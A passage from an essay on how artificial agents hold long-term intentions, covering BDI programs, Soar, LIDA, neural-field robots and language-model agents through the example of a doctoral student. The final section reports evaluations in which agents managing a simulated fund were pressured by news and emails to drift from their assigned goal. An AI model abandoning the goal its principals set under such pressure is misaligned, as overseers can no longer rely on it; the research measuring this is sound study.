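| She can finish if she takes a part-time job, and she still has her reasons for wanting the degree | Keeps the goal and looks for a job | Keeps the goal and looks for a job | Keeps the goal and looks for a job |
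| Nobody can finish without funding | Keeps the goal | Drops the goal | Drops the goal |
| She can finish, but the cuts have also abolished the research posts she wanted the degree for | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | Drops the goal |

In the second row, blind Ana intends to do something she believes she cannot do, which breaks Bratman's requirement that intentions fit with beliefs. In the third, single-minded Ana works nights in a café for a degree she no longer has any reason to want. Open-mindedness looks best here, but it requires the agent to keep track of its reasons as well as its chances of success. Braubach and Pokahr's *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* cites experiments from 1991 in which the best strategy depended on the environment. The faster the environment changed, the more flexible an agent had to be about its goals.

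These strategies determine when an agent gives up a goal, but not when it acts on one. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of timing with an imagined household robot. The first version puts each new order on top of a stack, so it interrupts a trip for beer to clean the house, and then leaves the cleaning to clear snow off a car. The next version keeps its orders in a queue and puts each one off until the last moment, so a delay at a bridge makes it miss the shop's closing time. A third version can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. It starts three hours of cleaning at noon, and so never does the shopping it had planned for two o'clock. The paper proposes treating an intention as an action paired with a time, and using a database to keep these pairs consistent with one another and with the robot's beliefs.

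### Goals that lie idle

Ana has long periods when she can do nothing towards her doctorate, and early BDI programs handled such periods badly. Braubach and Pokahr explain that a goal in PRS lasted only while the program had a plan to carry out for it. A program with the goal of buying a book would therefore lose that goal if nobody was selling the book that day.

Later systems store goals separately from plans and track each goal's status. In the life cycle that Braubach and Pokahr use, a goal is active if the program may look for ways to pursue it. It is suspended if the circumstances it depends on do not hold, and an option if the program has set it aside, perhaps for a more important goal. They add a "paused" state for active goals when the program has no plan to carry out for them. A paused goal still keeps out less important goals that conflict with it.

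They tested the idea with programs that trade books. The buyer's goal comes with an instruction to try again every ten seconds until the buyer has the book or the deadline passes. A programmer can also specify a condition that reactivates a goal, such as the arrival of a new seller. The selling program has what Braubach and Pokahr call an interest goal, one that the agent does not expect to be able to bring about. It has no plan for selling its book, but a different part of the program answers requests from buyers, and the goal succeeds if a buyer agrees on a price. Wanting one's football team to win is a similar goal. Both are closer to wishes or hopes than to intentions, although the seller has a way of responding when a buyer makes a request.

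The engagement account of occurrent states left open whether Ana's intention is engaged all day because it keeps her from wondering about a career in nursing. A paused goal in a program helps with this question because one can inspect the code. If the program checks the paused goal only when a conflicting option comes up, the goal is engaged at those moments and standing in between, even though programmers call it "active" throughout. People may work differently, but a goal can prevent something without being engaged the whole time.

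Sardina and Padgham's programming language, CANPLAN2, handles goals whose current plans have all halted. Its goals take the form Goal(s, P, f), meaning "achieve s by means of P, and give up if f becomes true". In one example, a robot adopts the goal of having a clean room whenever the room is dirty and the robot is not busy, and gives up if other work arrives. Such goals are declarative because they specify a result as well as a procedure. If someone else cleans the room, the robot stops, whereas a robot with only instructions to mop might continue.

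It is hard for an agent to know how long to wait when no plan works. Suppose a thirsty agent decides to buy a can of soda but finds that the shop has sold out. Sardina and Padgham observe that a program in AgentSpeak, an earlier language, might give up on quenching its thirst. A program in CANPLAN2's predecessor might wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. A CANPLAN2 program drops the goal of buying soda and buys a bottle of water. If there were no water either, it would keep the goal of quenching its thirst and wait. Similarly, Ana should give up on a grant that no longer exists without giving up the doctorate.

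A program with many idle goals also needs a way to choose which of them to think about. In *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, Norman (1997) attaches alarms to goals so that only a few of the most pressing ones reach the planner at a time. An opportunity to satisfy an idle goal can affect its alarm, much as the poster about a visiting speaker reminds Ana of her thesis.

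Some goals restrict how an agent gets somewhere as well as where it ends up. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) gives BDI programs goals of this kind, such as reaching a place without ever climbing a slope of more than 5 per cent. The paper expresses a Mars rover's goal of reaching position (x, y) without falling into a hole on the way as "¬hole U at_xy", where U stands for "until". The part about the hole has no plan of its own and only restricts the plans for everything else.

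Each intention in this system is a stack of goals and subgoals. Each item in the stack has a small diagram of its goal's stages and a marker showing which stage the program has reached. When an event affects a goal, the program moves that goal's marker, even if it is not currently working on the goal. If two intentions require the rover to be in a certain place, arriving there for one counts towards the other. An intention can therefore change considerably while it is suspended. Bartlett, who identifies occurrent states with internally active ones, would have to decide whether moving a marker is enough activity to make the suspended intention occurrent.

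### Robots that forget their deliveries

None of these programs forgets its goals, because the whole list is always available. Soar is more like a person in this respect. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar as a general architecture for building agents, with a working memory and three long-term memories. Procedural memory holds if-then rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds past experiences. The rules respond only to what is in working memory.

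This creates a chicken-and-egg problem for delayed intentions (Li and Laird, 2013, *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*). If a goal is in semantic memory but not in working memory, no rule can recognise an opportunity to act on it. The agent would have to retrieve the goal first, but it has no reason to do so until it has recognised the opportunity.

Storing the goal as a rule would avoid the problem. A rule to pick up any red object would apply whenever a red object was in view, much like the if-then plans that psychologists study. But Soar's rules cannot inspect one another, so an agent with this rule could not easily list its goals or consider this one when planning something else. Li and Laird instead put the goals in semantic memory and looked for ways to retrieve them in time to act on them.

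Their agent controlled a simulated robot that patrolled rooms, picking up objects and delivering them to other rooms. Descriptions of the deliveries were in Soar's semantic memory from the start, and did not fade. Copies in working memory faded according to ACT-R's activation equation, but with an adjustable decay rate instead of the fixed 0.5.

One strategy was to rehearse the goals so that they never left working memory. The robot did this either every 400 movements or whenever it entered a room. The table shows the percentage of deliveries it completed when it rehearsed 16 times on each occasion.

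| Decay rate | Rehearsing every 400 movements | Rehearsing on entering a room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.38 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.42 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.46 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Rehearsal worked perfectly up to a point and then failed almost completely, because it could not bring back a delivery that had faded from working memory. It could also take up more than 9 per cent of the agent's time, as it did in one condition with 64 repetitions. When the robot moved more slowly, rehearsing when it entered a room worked less well, because more time passed between the doorway and the object.

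The other strategy was to retrieve all the unfinished deliveries from semantic memory at the same moments. At low decay rates, this worked less well than rehearsal, but it continued to work at rates where rehearsal had failed, because the robot could recover deliveries it had forgotten. Retrieving at regular intervals led to more deliveries than retrieving at doorways, but took more retrievals per completed delivery (19.3 compared with 12.3 at a decay rate of 0.54), because the robot was more likely to find something to do at a doorway.

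An agent that retrieves all its goals can handle only a limited number, since the first ones may fade before it reaches the last. Li and Laird's formula puts this limit at about 1,490 deliveries at a decay rate of 0.5 and 38 at 0.9. Ana's few dozen intentions would be well within the limit at the lower rate, although she presumably does not review all of them whenever she walks through a door.

People often rely on spontaneous retrieval instead, and researchers have added this to Soar too. In *Spontaneous Retrieval for Prospective Memory*, activation spreads from what the agent perceives to items in long-term memory. When the goal becomes the most active item, it enters working memory without a rule triggering the retrieval. The agent did better when its goal specified the cue in more detail, and in some conditions it did worse after a longer delay. Both results resemble findings about people.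 In *Spontaneous Retrieval from Long-Term Memory for a Cognitive Architecture*, Li and Laird (2015) found that the mechanism also improved agents' performance on a word puzzle.

### A record that nothing reads

Suppose the imaginary program with Ana's goals loses every line of code that reads its list of intentions. The entry "finish the doctorate" is still in the list, but the program now accepts the place on the boat, ignores a message about grants and does nothing when a chapter is due. It is very hard to believe that the program still intends to finish, as it would if the entry alone were the intention. For the same reason, Andi did not seem to believe the stored sentence about giraffes.

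In the edited program, no event would lead the program to use the entry. This differs from a case in which the code is intact but has had no occasion to read the entry. A goal with a reawakening condition, for example, may never be read because the condition never comes true, just as a fragile glass may never be struck. A programmer could restore the deleted code, but that shows only that the program could acquire the intention again.

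Li and Laird's rehearsing robots were in a similar position. At a decay rate of 0.5, every delivery was still in semantic memory, but the robots completed none of them, because nothing in the program would retrieve a delivery after it had faded from working memory. Li and Laird say that these robots had forgotten their goals, which seems right even though the robots had a perfect record of them. Adding a rule that retrieved deliveries at doorways would have changed what the robots were disposed to do without changing the record.

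The effect of a record also depends on how the program reads it. If the code treated the list as an archive of finished projects, "finish the doctorate" would make the program stop working on the thesis. The first two versions of Bobby could store the same order for beer, but one would abandon it as soon as another order arrived, while the other would put it off until the shop was about to close.

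This suggests a reply to Grünbaum, who argued that notes in the head would be no better than Leonard Shelby's notes to himself. On the account Grünbaum prefers, remembering a commitment is a change in the commitment itself, from standing to occurrent, as it enters working memory and begins to operate there. Soar's deliveries fit this description fairly well. When the robot retrieves a delivery from memory, its rules start the search for the object without first reassessing whether to make the delivery. So a stored description can preserve a commitment if the program that retrieves it acts on it as already decided. Grünbaum could fairly answer that the commitment then depends on the rules as much as on the description.

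It does not follow that the interpreter, the part of the program that reads and acts on the records, is a component of each intention. The same interpreter serves the doctorate, the library books and the dentist, and only the records differ. Similarly, a piece of card is a train ticket only because inspectors will accept it, but the inspectors are not part of the ticket. Someone who thinks intentions are stored goals can therefore say that the intention is the record, provided there is an interpreter to act on it. Someone who accepts the constitution claim will say that the intention is the program's tendency to filter, plan and act in certain ways, and that the record and the interpreter together are the basis of that tendency. Both can accept that the edited program has no intention to finish, and that the unedited program keeps its intention while the computer is switched off for the night.

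The constitution claim and the stored-goal view differ on programs that have the tendencies without the record. Bratman and colleagues mention researchers who tried to make robots fast enough by compiling the robots' knowledge in advance, so that the robots had no explicit symbols to manipulate while running. Suppose a programmer compiled the doctorate program in this way. It would have one rule for refusing boats, another for applying for grants and many more, but no entry that meant "finish the doctorate". The program could still intend to finish on the constitution claim, but not on the stored-goal view, unless the pattern of rules itself counted as a stored goal.

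The compiled program would be harder to change. A programmer can make the original program give up the doctorate by deleting one entry, which removes all the tendencies that depend on it. In the compiled version, every rule would have to check whether the doctorate was still possible. Otherwise the program would go on refusing boats after the university had abolished doctorates, and it would fail the same test as Tom, who went on collecting teaching certificates after losing any chance of a teaching career. A programmer could add the check to every rule, and the program would then pass the test without storing the goal as an entry. But that would be laborious, and the easiest way to make an agent's tendencies change together is to give it an explicit goal.

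Even when the interpreter works, a BDI program may have much less than people usually mean by an intention. Bridewell (2022) argues in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that "belief", "desire" and "intention" mean less in these programs than in ordinary life. Knowing what someone plans to do helps other people predict which objects and events will matter to her, but knowing a BDI program's plans may not help them make such predictions about the program. If Ana intends to finish her doctorate, her friends can expect her to stop at a poster about a speaker on her topic. A BDI program with the same goal would not respond to the poster unless someone had written a rule about posters.

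## Two cognitive models with long-term intentions: LIDA and neural fields

LIDA, a model of the mind developed at the University of Memphis, suggests how an agent might notice the poster without a hand-written rule. When a LIDA agent forms a long-term intention, it also creates small processes that draw its attention to relevant things. In a rival model from Bochum in Germany, an intention is a peak of activity in a simulated population of neurons. The two models suggest different answers about what Ana has when she is not thinking about her doctorate.

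### How LIDA works

LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that negotiated with US Navy sailors by email about their next jobs. *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, describes a mind as a control structure that keeps answering the question "What do I do next?" LIDA does this in cycles, each of which would take a person about 200 to 500 milliseconds. The cycles overlap, so as many as ten can start in a second.

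A cycle has three phases. First, the agent updates its model of the current situation, using what it perceives and the memories this brings back. The model usually contains far more than the agent can deal with, so in the second phase the agent selects from it using codelets, small pieces of code that each perform one task and run only under the right conditions. An attention codelet searches the situation model for one sort of content, such as loud noises, and enters what it finds in a competition. The most active entry wins, and its content is broadcast to almost every other part of the system. In the third phase, the agent updates its memories from the broadcast and selects an action that suits the broadcast content.

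LIDA takes the idea of the broadcast from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the contents of consciousness are those broadcast to the whole system. Franklin and colleagues call the winning content "conscious" only in this functional sense and do not claim that a LIDA agent experiences anything.

### How the agent commits itself

Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues extend LIDA from single cycles to goals that take years in *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*. At ten cycles a second, four years would be more than a billion cycles. They adapt Pacherie's three-level model and define a distal intention as a goal that the agent cannot fulfil immediately. An agent that intends to put on a green shirt can plan the whole series of movements in advance, but nobody can do that for a doctorate, one of the paper's examples.

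Suppose that in March an old teacher asks Ana whether she has thought of doing a doctorate. In LIDA, she would come to intend it as follows.

1. A codelet builds the option "do a doctorate", which is an imagined event in the situation model, and the option wins a broadcast.
2. No ready response is strong enough to win, so Ana starts to deliberate, and this starts a timer. The thought of four years on little money wins a broadcast as an objector and stops the timer. Then she remembers how much she enjoyed her last long essay. This is a supporter, and it restarts the timer with less time on it. The time runs out before another objector appears, and the option becomes a goal.
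3. Ana cannot achieve the goal yet, so she selects an internal action, that of committing herself. It adds to the situation model a representation of the doctorate as something to which she is committed.
4. If this representation also wins a broadcast, it enters transient episodic memory, where unreinforced memories last a few hours or a day.
5. Whatever has not faded from there by the time the agent is offline, which for people means REM sleep, passes into long-term memory.

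The timer guarantees that deliberation ends, which matters to any agent with limited time. Smaller decisions can skip the second step. For example, someone who opens an almost empty fridge can commit to going shopping tomorrow without any debate.

The last two steps apply to Ana's first night as a future doctoral student, which posed a problem for Russell's view that an intention is an early stage of an action. If LIDA is right, her intention already exists when she falls asleep, but it is most easily lost then and becomes lasting while she sleeps.

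### At the noticeboard

When an agent decides on a goal, it also generates an intention codelet, which searches the situation model for anything relevant to that goal. This codelet fades slowly, so it can still be there months later when Ana walks past the noticeboard.

The board has a large photograph of a lost cat, a card about a room to let and a notice about a grant. All three enter Ana's situation model. For her brother, the cat would probably win the competition to be broadcast, because it is the most striking. Ana's intention codelet, however, finds the notice and enters it in the competition. An entry's activation depends on its content, how well it matches what the codelet searches for, and the codelet's own activation, so the notice can win even though the cat is more striking. Once the system has broadcast the notice, a stored routine for tearing off paper strips becomes a candidate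 for action, and Ana takes one. Kronsted and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain how people can suddenly be reminded of a goal they have not thought about for a while.

The codelet gains activation because it brought something to the broadcast, which makes it more likely to succeed again. If Ana thinks of the doctorate itself, the record of her intention in long-term memory also gains activation. The grant form begins to acquire incentive salience, LIDA's measure of how much an agent wants or dreads something. The model separates wanting from liking. Few students enjoy a comprehensive examination, but a student working towards a doctorate can come to want to take it because it leads to the degree. Obstacles to the goal can lose incentive salience in the same way. As Ana learns what a doctorate involves, she also acquires new codelets, perhaps including one that responds to news about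 archives.

### The agent's story about itself

Kronsted and colleagues think that many distal intentions come from a self-narrative, a causal account of how the agent came to be where it is. The narrative begins with memories that the agent often uses in deliberation. Each broadcast makes such a memory more active and so more likely to return. The agent also picks up stories from films, books and other people, forgetting the details but keeping outlines such as the reluctant hero. When a memory and an outline are available together, a codelet can join them, and over years these combinations grow into a life story. The whole story soon becomes too big to broadcast, so the agent works with a synopsis.

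The story then supplies supporters and objectors. In one example, a father gets an email saying that his son's favourite action figure is back in stock. His wish to be a loving parent, unlike his own cold parents, supports buying it. Before the timer runs out, he remembers his intention not to buy from companies that exploit their workers. This intention becomes an objector. It belongs to a part of his story in which he sets a better example than his own father did.

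The example suggests that a self-narrative settles less than one might expect, since the same story, about being a better parent than his own parents were, provides a reason on each side. The decision depends on which part of the story wins a broadcast before the time is up. A self-narrative better explains why certain goals occur to someone at all. If Ana thinks of herself as the person in her family who finishes things, a doctorate may appeal to her more when her teacher mentions it, and leaving halfway may appeal to her less. Her story would not explain why she chose canals over lighthouses, since either topic would suit it equally well.

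### A disposition with a scattered basis

Once Ana has her intention, LIDA stores it in at least three places: a record in long-term memory, codelets that respond to relevant events, and changes in how much she wants things. Together these would give her most of the tendencies that the multi-track account ascribes to her. She notices the poster because of a codelet, can tell her aunt about next year because of the record, and is dismayed when the archive closes because she has come to want what it contains. LIDA therefore shows how a multi-track disposition could have a basis with several parts.

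Ana could also lose some of these parts and keep others. If the record faded but the codelets and the changed wants remained, she would still stop at posters and want to take her examination, but she would have trouble saying what it was all for, rather like Al in his kitchen. If only the record remained, she would give her aunt the right answer every Christmas but walk past every poster. On the multi-track account, she partly has the intention in both cases. The cases are harder for someone who identifies the intention with a stored goal, because the codelet also specifies the goal through what it searches for. If only the record counts as the stored goal, Ana has lost her intention in the first case, although she behaves much as before. If the codelet's specification counts too, there are two stored goals, and it is unclear which is the intention.

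Kronsted and colleagues would not choose between them. They regard talk of intentions as shorthand for processes spread across the system, and describe commitment as emerging from memory, perception and learning together.

Whether Ana's intention is standing depends on which part one considers. The record is idle until something retrieves it, but the codelet constantly searches the situation model. Bartlett's account counts internally active states as occurrent, so on that account her intention may be occurrent all day, even if she has not thought of the doctorate since breakfast. Because LIDA's codelets run in parallel, this search would not slow her other mental processes. But watching for a cue usually does slow people down, so a codelet explains being reminded while thinking about something else better than it explains deliberate monitoring.

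### Commitment or just a strong preference?

The model is weaker on what distinguishes intending from wanting. When Ana's friend offers her the boat trip, Bratman's filter would remove the option before she weighed it. In LIDA, her intention to finish has to win a broadcast to affect the deliberation, and if the thought of the sea is vivid enough, it may not win in time. Kronsted and colleagues say that a distal intention gains activation with each broadcast until it may "outweigh other considerations", but a strong desire works the same way. They endorse Bratman's claim that intentions control conduct, yet this part of their model gives intentions only influence. They could reply that real people are often tempted away from their plans, and that a perfect filter would be unrealistic.

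The commitment action marks the doctorate as settled, which ought to make the difference, but the model describes no further effect of this mark once the agent has stored it. The later effects all come from activation, codelets and incentive salience, which an agent can acquire without committing itself. In another example, someone meets inspiring people and thinks of becoming a journalist. Television programmes and encouragement from parents keep bringing the thought back, and in time it generates its own codelets. This person may be drifting into journalism much as Tom was drifting into teaching.

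The vocabulary makes the problem hard to see, because Kronsted and colleagues use "goal" and "intention" as synonyms and allow distal intentions that the agent is not committed to. An older glossary by CCRG, the Memphis group behind LIDA, defined a goal as a desire to change the environment, or one's relation to it, in a particular way, and an intention as the resolve to achieve a goal. If the model kept this distinction, the mark of commitment could have an effect of its own, such as stopping options that conflict with the goal from starting a deliberation.

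### Codelets that fade and codelets that linger

LIDA deletes an attention codelet when its activation falls below a minimum. An intention codelet stays active by finding cues, so it can be deleted if it finds none. Suppose Ana intends to repaint her kitchen before her lease ends in three years, and nothing reminds her of paint for the first two. The codelet may be gone by then. The record of her intention might survive, and seeing a paint shop could still retrieve it by association, so she would not have lost the intention altogether. But she would be less likely to notice the shop.

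This need not happen to every neglected intention. Franklin and colleagues explain that many of LIDA's quantities decay along an S-shaped curve, and that some items fade so slowly that they never seem to disappear. Whether the intention about the kitchen would last that long depends on parameter values that nobody has set.

The opposite problem arises when Ana no longer needs a codelet. If she gives up the doctorate, its codelet should go at once, but the model can remove it only through decay. Until then it would keep drawing her attention to grants, and each success would strengthen it. People do seem to keep noticing things related to a task for a short time after finishing it, but it is less plausible that the codelet would persist for years after Ana had become a nurse. A similar loop could affect the intentions she still has, because those that win broadcasts become stronger. Her intention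 to get the doctorate might then crowd out those about the kitchen, her aunt and the dentist.

Only a simulation could show how serious these problems are, and Kronsted and colleagues do not report one. They also leave out how an agent generates a new codelet. This is a large omission, because a codelet for the doctorate has to respond to a notice that mentions only money, and something must supply the link between the two. Other LIDA agents have been run, and some resemble people on short tasks. In one test, an agent had to indicate which side of a screen a target appeared on. It took 360 milliseconds on average when a cue had just appeared on the same side and 380 when the cue had been on the other side, which is close to the human result. That test provides evidence only about single cycles, and in 2016 Franklin and colleagues listed deliberate decision-making, the second step in Ana's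 case, as not yet implemented in any agent. Even with a plausible design, LIDA's intentions might not last, because much would also depend on the decay rates, as it did for Li and Laird's delivery robots.

### An intention as a peak of activity

The second model does run, though on a much simpler task. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) begins with the problem of stability. Neural activity changes constantly, yet an agent must keep to its intention despite noise and distractions, then let go of it when the action is done.

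Their building block is the neural field. Imagine a row of neurons, each of which responds most to a particular hue, arranged from red to violet. If the neurons around purple are very active and the others are not, the field has a peak at purple. With minor changes to the notation, the activation u at position x and time t obeys this equation:

τ · du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) · σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

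Here τ sets how fast the field changes. The term −u pulls activation back after any disturbance, h is a negative resting level, and S is the input from outside the field. The integral sums the neurons' effects on one another. The function σ is close to 0 when activation is below the threshold of zero and close to 1 above it, so only active neurons affect the rest. The weight ω is positive between nearby neurons, which excite each other, and negative between distant ones, which inhibit each other.

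A peak can therefore support itself. In the simplest case, a single node, the integral reduces to a constant c that the node adds to its own activation whenever that activation is above the threshold. In this example, h is −2, and the input rises from 0 to 2.5 and then falls back. The table shows where the activation settles at each stage for two values of c.

| Input | Activation if c = 1.5 | Activation if c = 3 |
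|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 (off) | −2 (off) |
| rises to 2.5 | 2 (on) | 3.5 (on) |
| falls to 1 | 0.5 (on) | 2 (on) |
| falls to 0 | −2 (off) | 1 (on) |

An input of 1 keeps both nodes on, although it would not have been enough to switch either on. This makes the agent's decisions stable, because a small drop in the input does not undo them. The node with the stronger self-excitation stays on even after the input has gone. Tekülve and Schöner call such activity self-sustained and use it to explain working memory.

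In the neural field model, an intention is in force while its node or peak is above the threshold. Each intention sends a prediction of its result to a second field, which also receives sensory input. When the two match, a peak forms in the second field and switches the intention off. Tekülve and Schöner call this match the condition of satisfaction, a term they take from John Searle. A separate node can end an intention that has failed. LIDA has no equally definite way to remove a fulfilled intention.

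### The painting robot

The agent is a simulated vehicle with a camera and an arm, in a world of small cubes that serve as canvases and taller blocks that serve as paint buckets. Putting paint of one colour on a canvas of another produces a third colour, according to arbitrary rules that the agent learns by trying. Its goal is to get a canvas of a particular colour, and it has to work out how.

In one sequence, a learned rule called for yellow paint. The agent had already seen four objects in that part of its world: a purple bucket, a purple canvas, a yellow canvas and a yellow bucket. Two cues, "yellow" and "tall", went to its memory of the scene. Each cue matched two objects, but only the yellow bucket matched both, so a peak formed at its position. The peak switched off a precondition node that had prevented the agent from driving, and the agent drove to the bucket.

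In a recording of a whole task, the agent collected paint and then tried to recall a canvas of the colour it needed. It had never seen one, so the recall failed about 22 seconds into the task. This released an intention to explore. The first object of the right colour was a bucket, so the agent explored further, found a suitable canvas and painted it. The intention to paint stayed active throughout, while about a dozen subordinate intentions and their outcomes switched on and off.

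Schöner's *Toward a DFT architecture of intentional agents* presents an earlier version in which the agent wanted to paint a cube yellow. When a purple cube turned yellow, the match ended the desire. The paper also explains why a peak at yellow is a desire in one field and a perception in another. The position of the peak determines what the state is about, and the field's connections to the rest of the system determine what kind of state it is. This is a further answer to Grünbaum's worry about Leonard Shelby, who could not tell whether his notes were intentions or reports. Wanting yellow and seeing yellow have different effects in the robot from the start, so it does not have to read a label to tell them apart.

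### Could a peak last four years?

The equation sets no time limit, so the node with c = 3 in the last row of the table would stay on for ever if nothing disturbed it. But it would have to stay on through four years of nights, crosswords and other disturbances. If inhibition from elsewhere brought its input below −1 for long enough, it would switch off and stay off after the inhibition stopped. Ana could then lose her intention to finish her doctorate in one afternoon, without having changed her mind.

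The number of intentions is also a problem. Distant parts of a field inhibit each other, so a field can hold only a few peaks at once, and some fields can hold only one. Tekülve and Schöner think this partly explains why working memory is so limited. Ana has dozens of intentions. Each could have its own node, but then dozens of nodes would have to stay active for months, all sending signals to the rest of her brain. On the engagement account, all her intentions, including the one about the dentist, would then be occurrent the whole time.

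It is more realistic to suppose that the peak comes and goes. In between, the model keeps a memory trace and the connections that the agent has learned, such as those that link yellow paint to its results. The memory trace is a slight rise in activation where a peak has been. It is too weak to affect other fields by itself, but a suitable cue or a general boost to the field can turn it back into a peak. Tekülve and Schöner suggest that memory traces are best thought of as "background", another of Searle's terms, and not as states that are themselves about anything. If the same holds for goals, Ana has no intention at three in the morning, but her brain can rebuild one from what it has kept.

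Their own robot gives a reason to resist this conclusion. While it is fetching paint, a precondition node holds its intention to apply the paint below the threshold. We would naturally say that the robot already intends to apply the paint, in whatever sense it intends anything. Once it has collected the paint, the inhibition ends and the intention becomes active without any new decision. The waiting intention thus has a trigger, a manifestation and a basis in the wiring, like any other disposition. Tekülve and Schöner could reply that the general intention to paint is active throughout and covers both steps. This is true of the robot, but Ana has no such active intention covering her plans while she is in dreamless sleep.

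The model leaves the matter open, because its traces are of objects and its goals do not change in this way. Tekülve and Schöner describe its goal states as "entirely trivial and static". The desired colour is always present, so the robot never has to choose it or recover it after a lapse. One could add a field for goals that leaves traces as the memory fields do. Ana's peak would then disappear in the evening, and the sight of her desk would restore it in the morning. In the existing memory fields, traces fade as new ones form elsewhere, so a busy year of other projects would threaten her goal more than a long sleep would.

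Tekülve and Schöner think that LIDA's elaborate memory systems could guide future versions of their model, and that the hard part would be finding a neural mechanism that does what the codelets do. The robot's waiting intentions suggest one candidate, a group of neurons that stays below threshold until something relevant raises it above. It could do much of what an intention codelet does at the noticeboard. Unlike the codelet, it would not have to search while it waited, so even on Bartlett's account Ana's intention could be standing until she saw the notice.

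## Long-term goals in language-model agents

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools, such as a browser or an email account, and feeds the results back to it. Such an agent usually keeps a long-term goal as a sentence in ordinary English, such as "get Ana's thesis submitted by June". It needs no special rule to connect a poster about a visiting speaker with Ana's thesis, because its training text already links visiting speakers with theses. But the model does nothing between runs, so something else has to preserve the goal until the next one.

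### Four places for a goal

Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The weights can give it general tendencies, such as following instructions. They do not contain Ana's deadline, because developers do not normally retrain a model for each user.

Her deadline can be in the context, which is the text the model is processing now, including the system prompt (the instructions that come first), the conversation so far and the results from tools. When a run ends, the software discards the context except for any parts it saves as notes, which it can copy into later contexts. A scheduler, an ordinary program with a list of times and events, starts the model again. An entry in that list may contain part of the goal, such as "1 March: check progress on the thesis".

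*Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, with 25 characters in a simulated town. The software kept a list of everything each character had observed, concluded and planned. When a character had to act, the software scored the entries for recency, importance and relevance, and put the highest-scoring ones into the model's context. The researchers gave a character called Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Five of the twelve characters she invited came. Three others said they had other commitments. The remaining four had expressed interest but never planned to go, so the party was in their memory only as something like a wish.

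Commercial agents now have the same parts. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory carries a user's projects and constraints into later conversations. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, ChatGPT also has scheduled tasks, which users can view, pause, edit or delete. Some tasks start when an event occurs.

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) is watching several websites for a flat that fits the user's budget. This may require no action for days and then a quick response.

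### From January to June

Suppose that in January of her fourth year Ana gives the job of getting her thesis submitted to an imaginary agent with these parts.

1. Instruction. Ana types "Get my thesis submitted by June", and the goal is now in the context.
2. Note. The agent saves a file with the goal, the deadline, the unfinished chapters and a reminder that the supervisor must approve the last chapter before binding. It asks the scheduler to start it on 1 March, or earlier if the supervisor writes.
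3. Idle period. The run ends and the software discards the context. For three weeks nothing computes anything about the thesis.
4. Wake-up. The supervisor emails comments on chapter five, and the scheduler starts the model.
5. Reloading. The software puts the note and the email into a new context.
6. Action. The agent estimates that the revisions will take two weeks, moves the binding appointment and sends Ana a list of changes.
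7. Updated note. It saves the new dates, and the run ends.

In the February run, the agent has only what the software saved from January. If Ana said in January that she cannot stand one of the local binders, and the agent left this out of the note, it may book that binder in February. Otherwise the goal works as Bratman's theory predicts. The plan is partial, the agent fills it in as information arrives, and it does not reconsider in February whether Ana should submit.

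### The goal while nothing is running

On Bartlett's account, occurrent states are internally active. This is hard to apply to sleeping people, because their neurons never stop firing, but that problem does not arise here. The file does not change during the three weeks, so the goal is standing. The same model may be answering thousands of other people in the meantime, but that activity has nothing to do with Ana's thesis.

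On the manifestation account, the goal is also a standing state, and any thoughts the agent has about the thesis in February would be the occurrent states. On the consciousness account, the goal is standing during the idle weeks, and also during the runs if language models are never conscious.

On the engagement account, the agent's goal seems to become engaged when the model starts, not while the scheduler is checking email. The scheduler may complicate this because it checks whether the supervisor sent each incoming email, which resembles Ana's watching for her bus stop. But it only compares two addresses, without using the agent's other goals or any information about the thesis.

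During a run, the goal is in the context and can affect every word the model produces, but the model can also produce text that the goal does not influence. On the engagement account, it would then be a standing goal even in the middle of a run.

If only occurrent states are mental, the agent has no goal during those three weeks. Otherwise, the claim that its goal persists seems as plausible here as it was for a BDI program on a computer switched off for the night. The persisting disposition belongs to the whole arrangement, because the note alone would do nothing if no later run loaded it.

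### Keeping to a goal over a long run

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Ana's goal lasts five months. Over that time, an agent with all the necessary skills could still fail by gradually shifting to a different goal, which researchers call goal drift.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. News reports and emails from unhappy colleagues then pushed the agent towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. The drift score is the amount by which this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent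 put into stocks that served its assigned goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would give a score of 0.2.

The four models drifted a lot when the goal was profit, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93, and less when it was low emissions, scoring between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell significantly when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal". With that addition, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

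Newer models do much better on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest. They then had the other models continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the goal.

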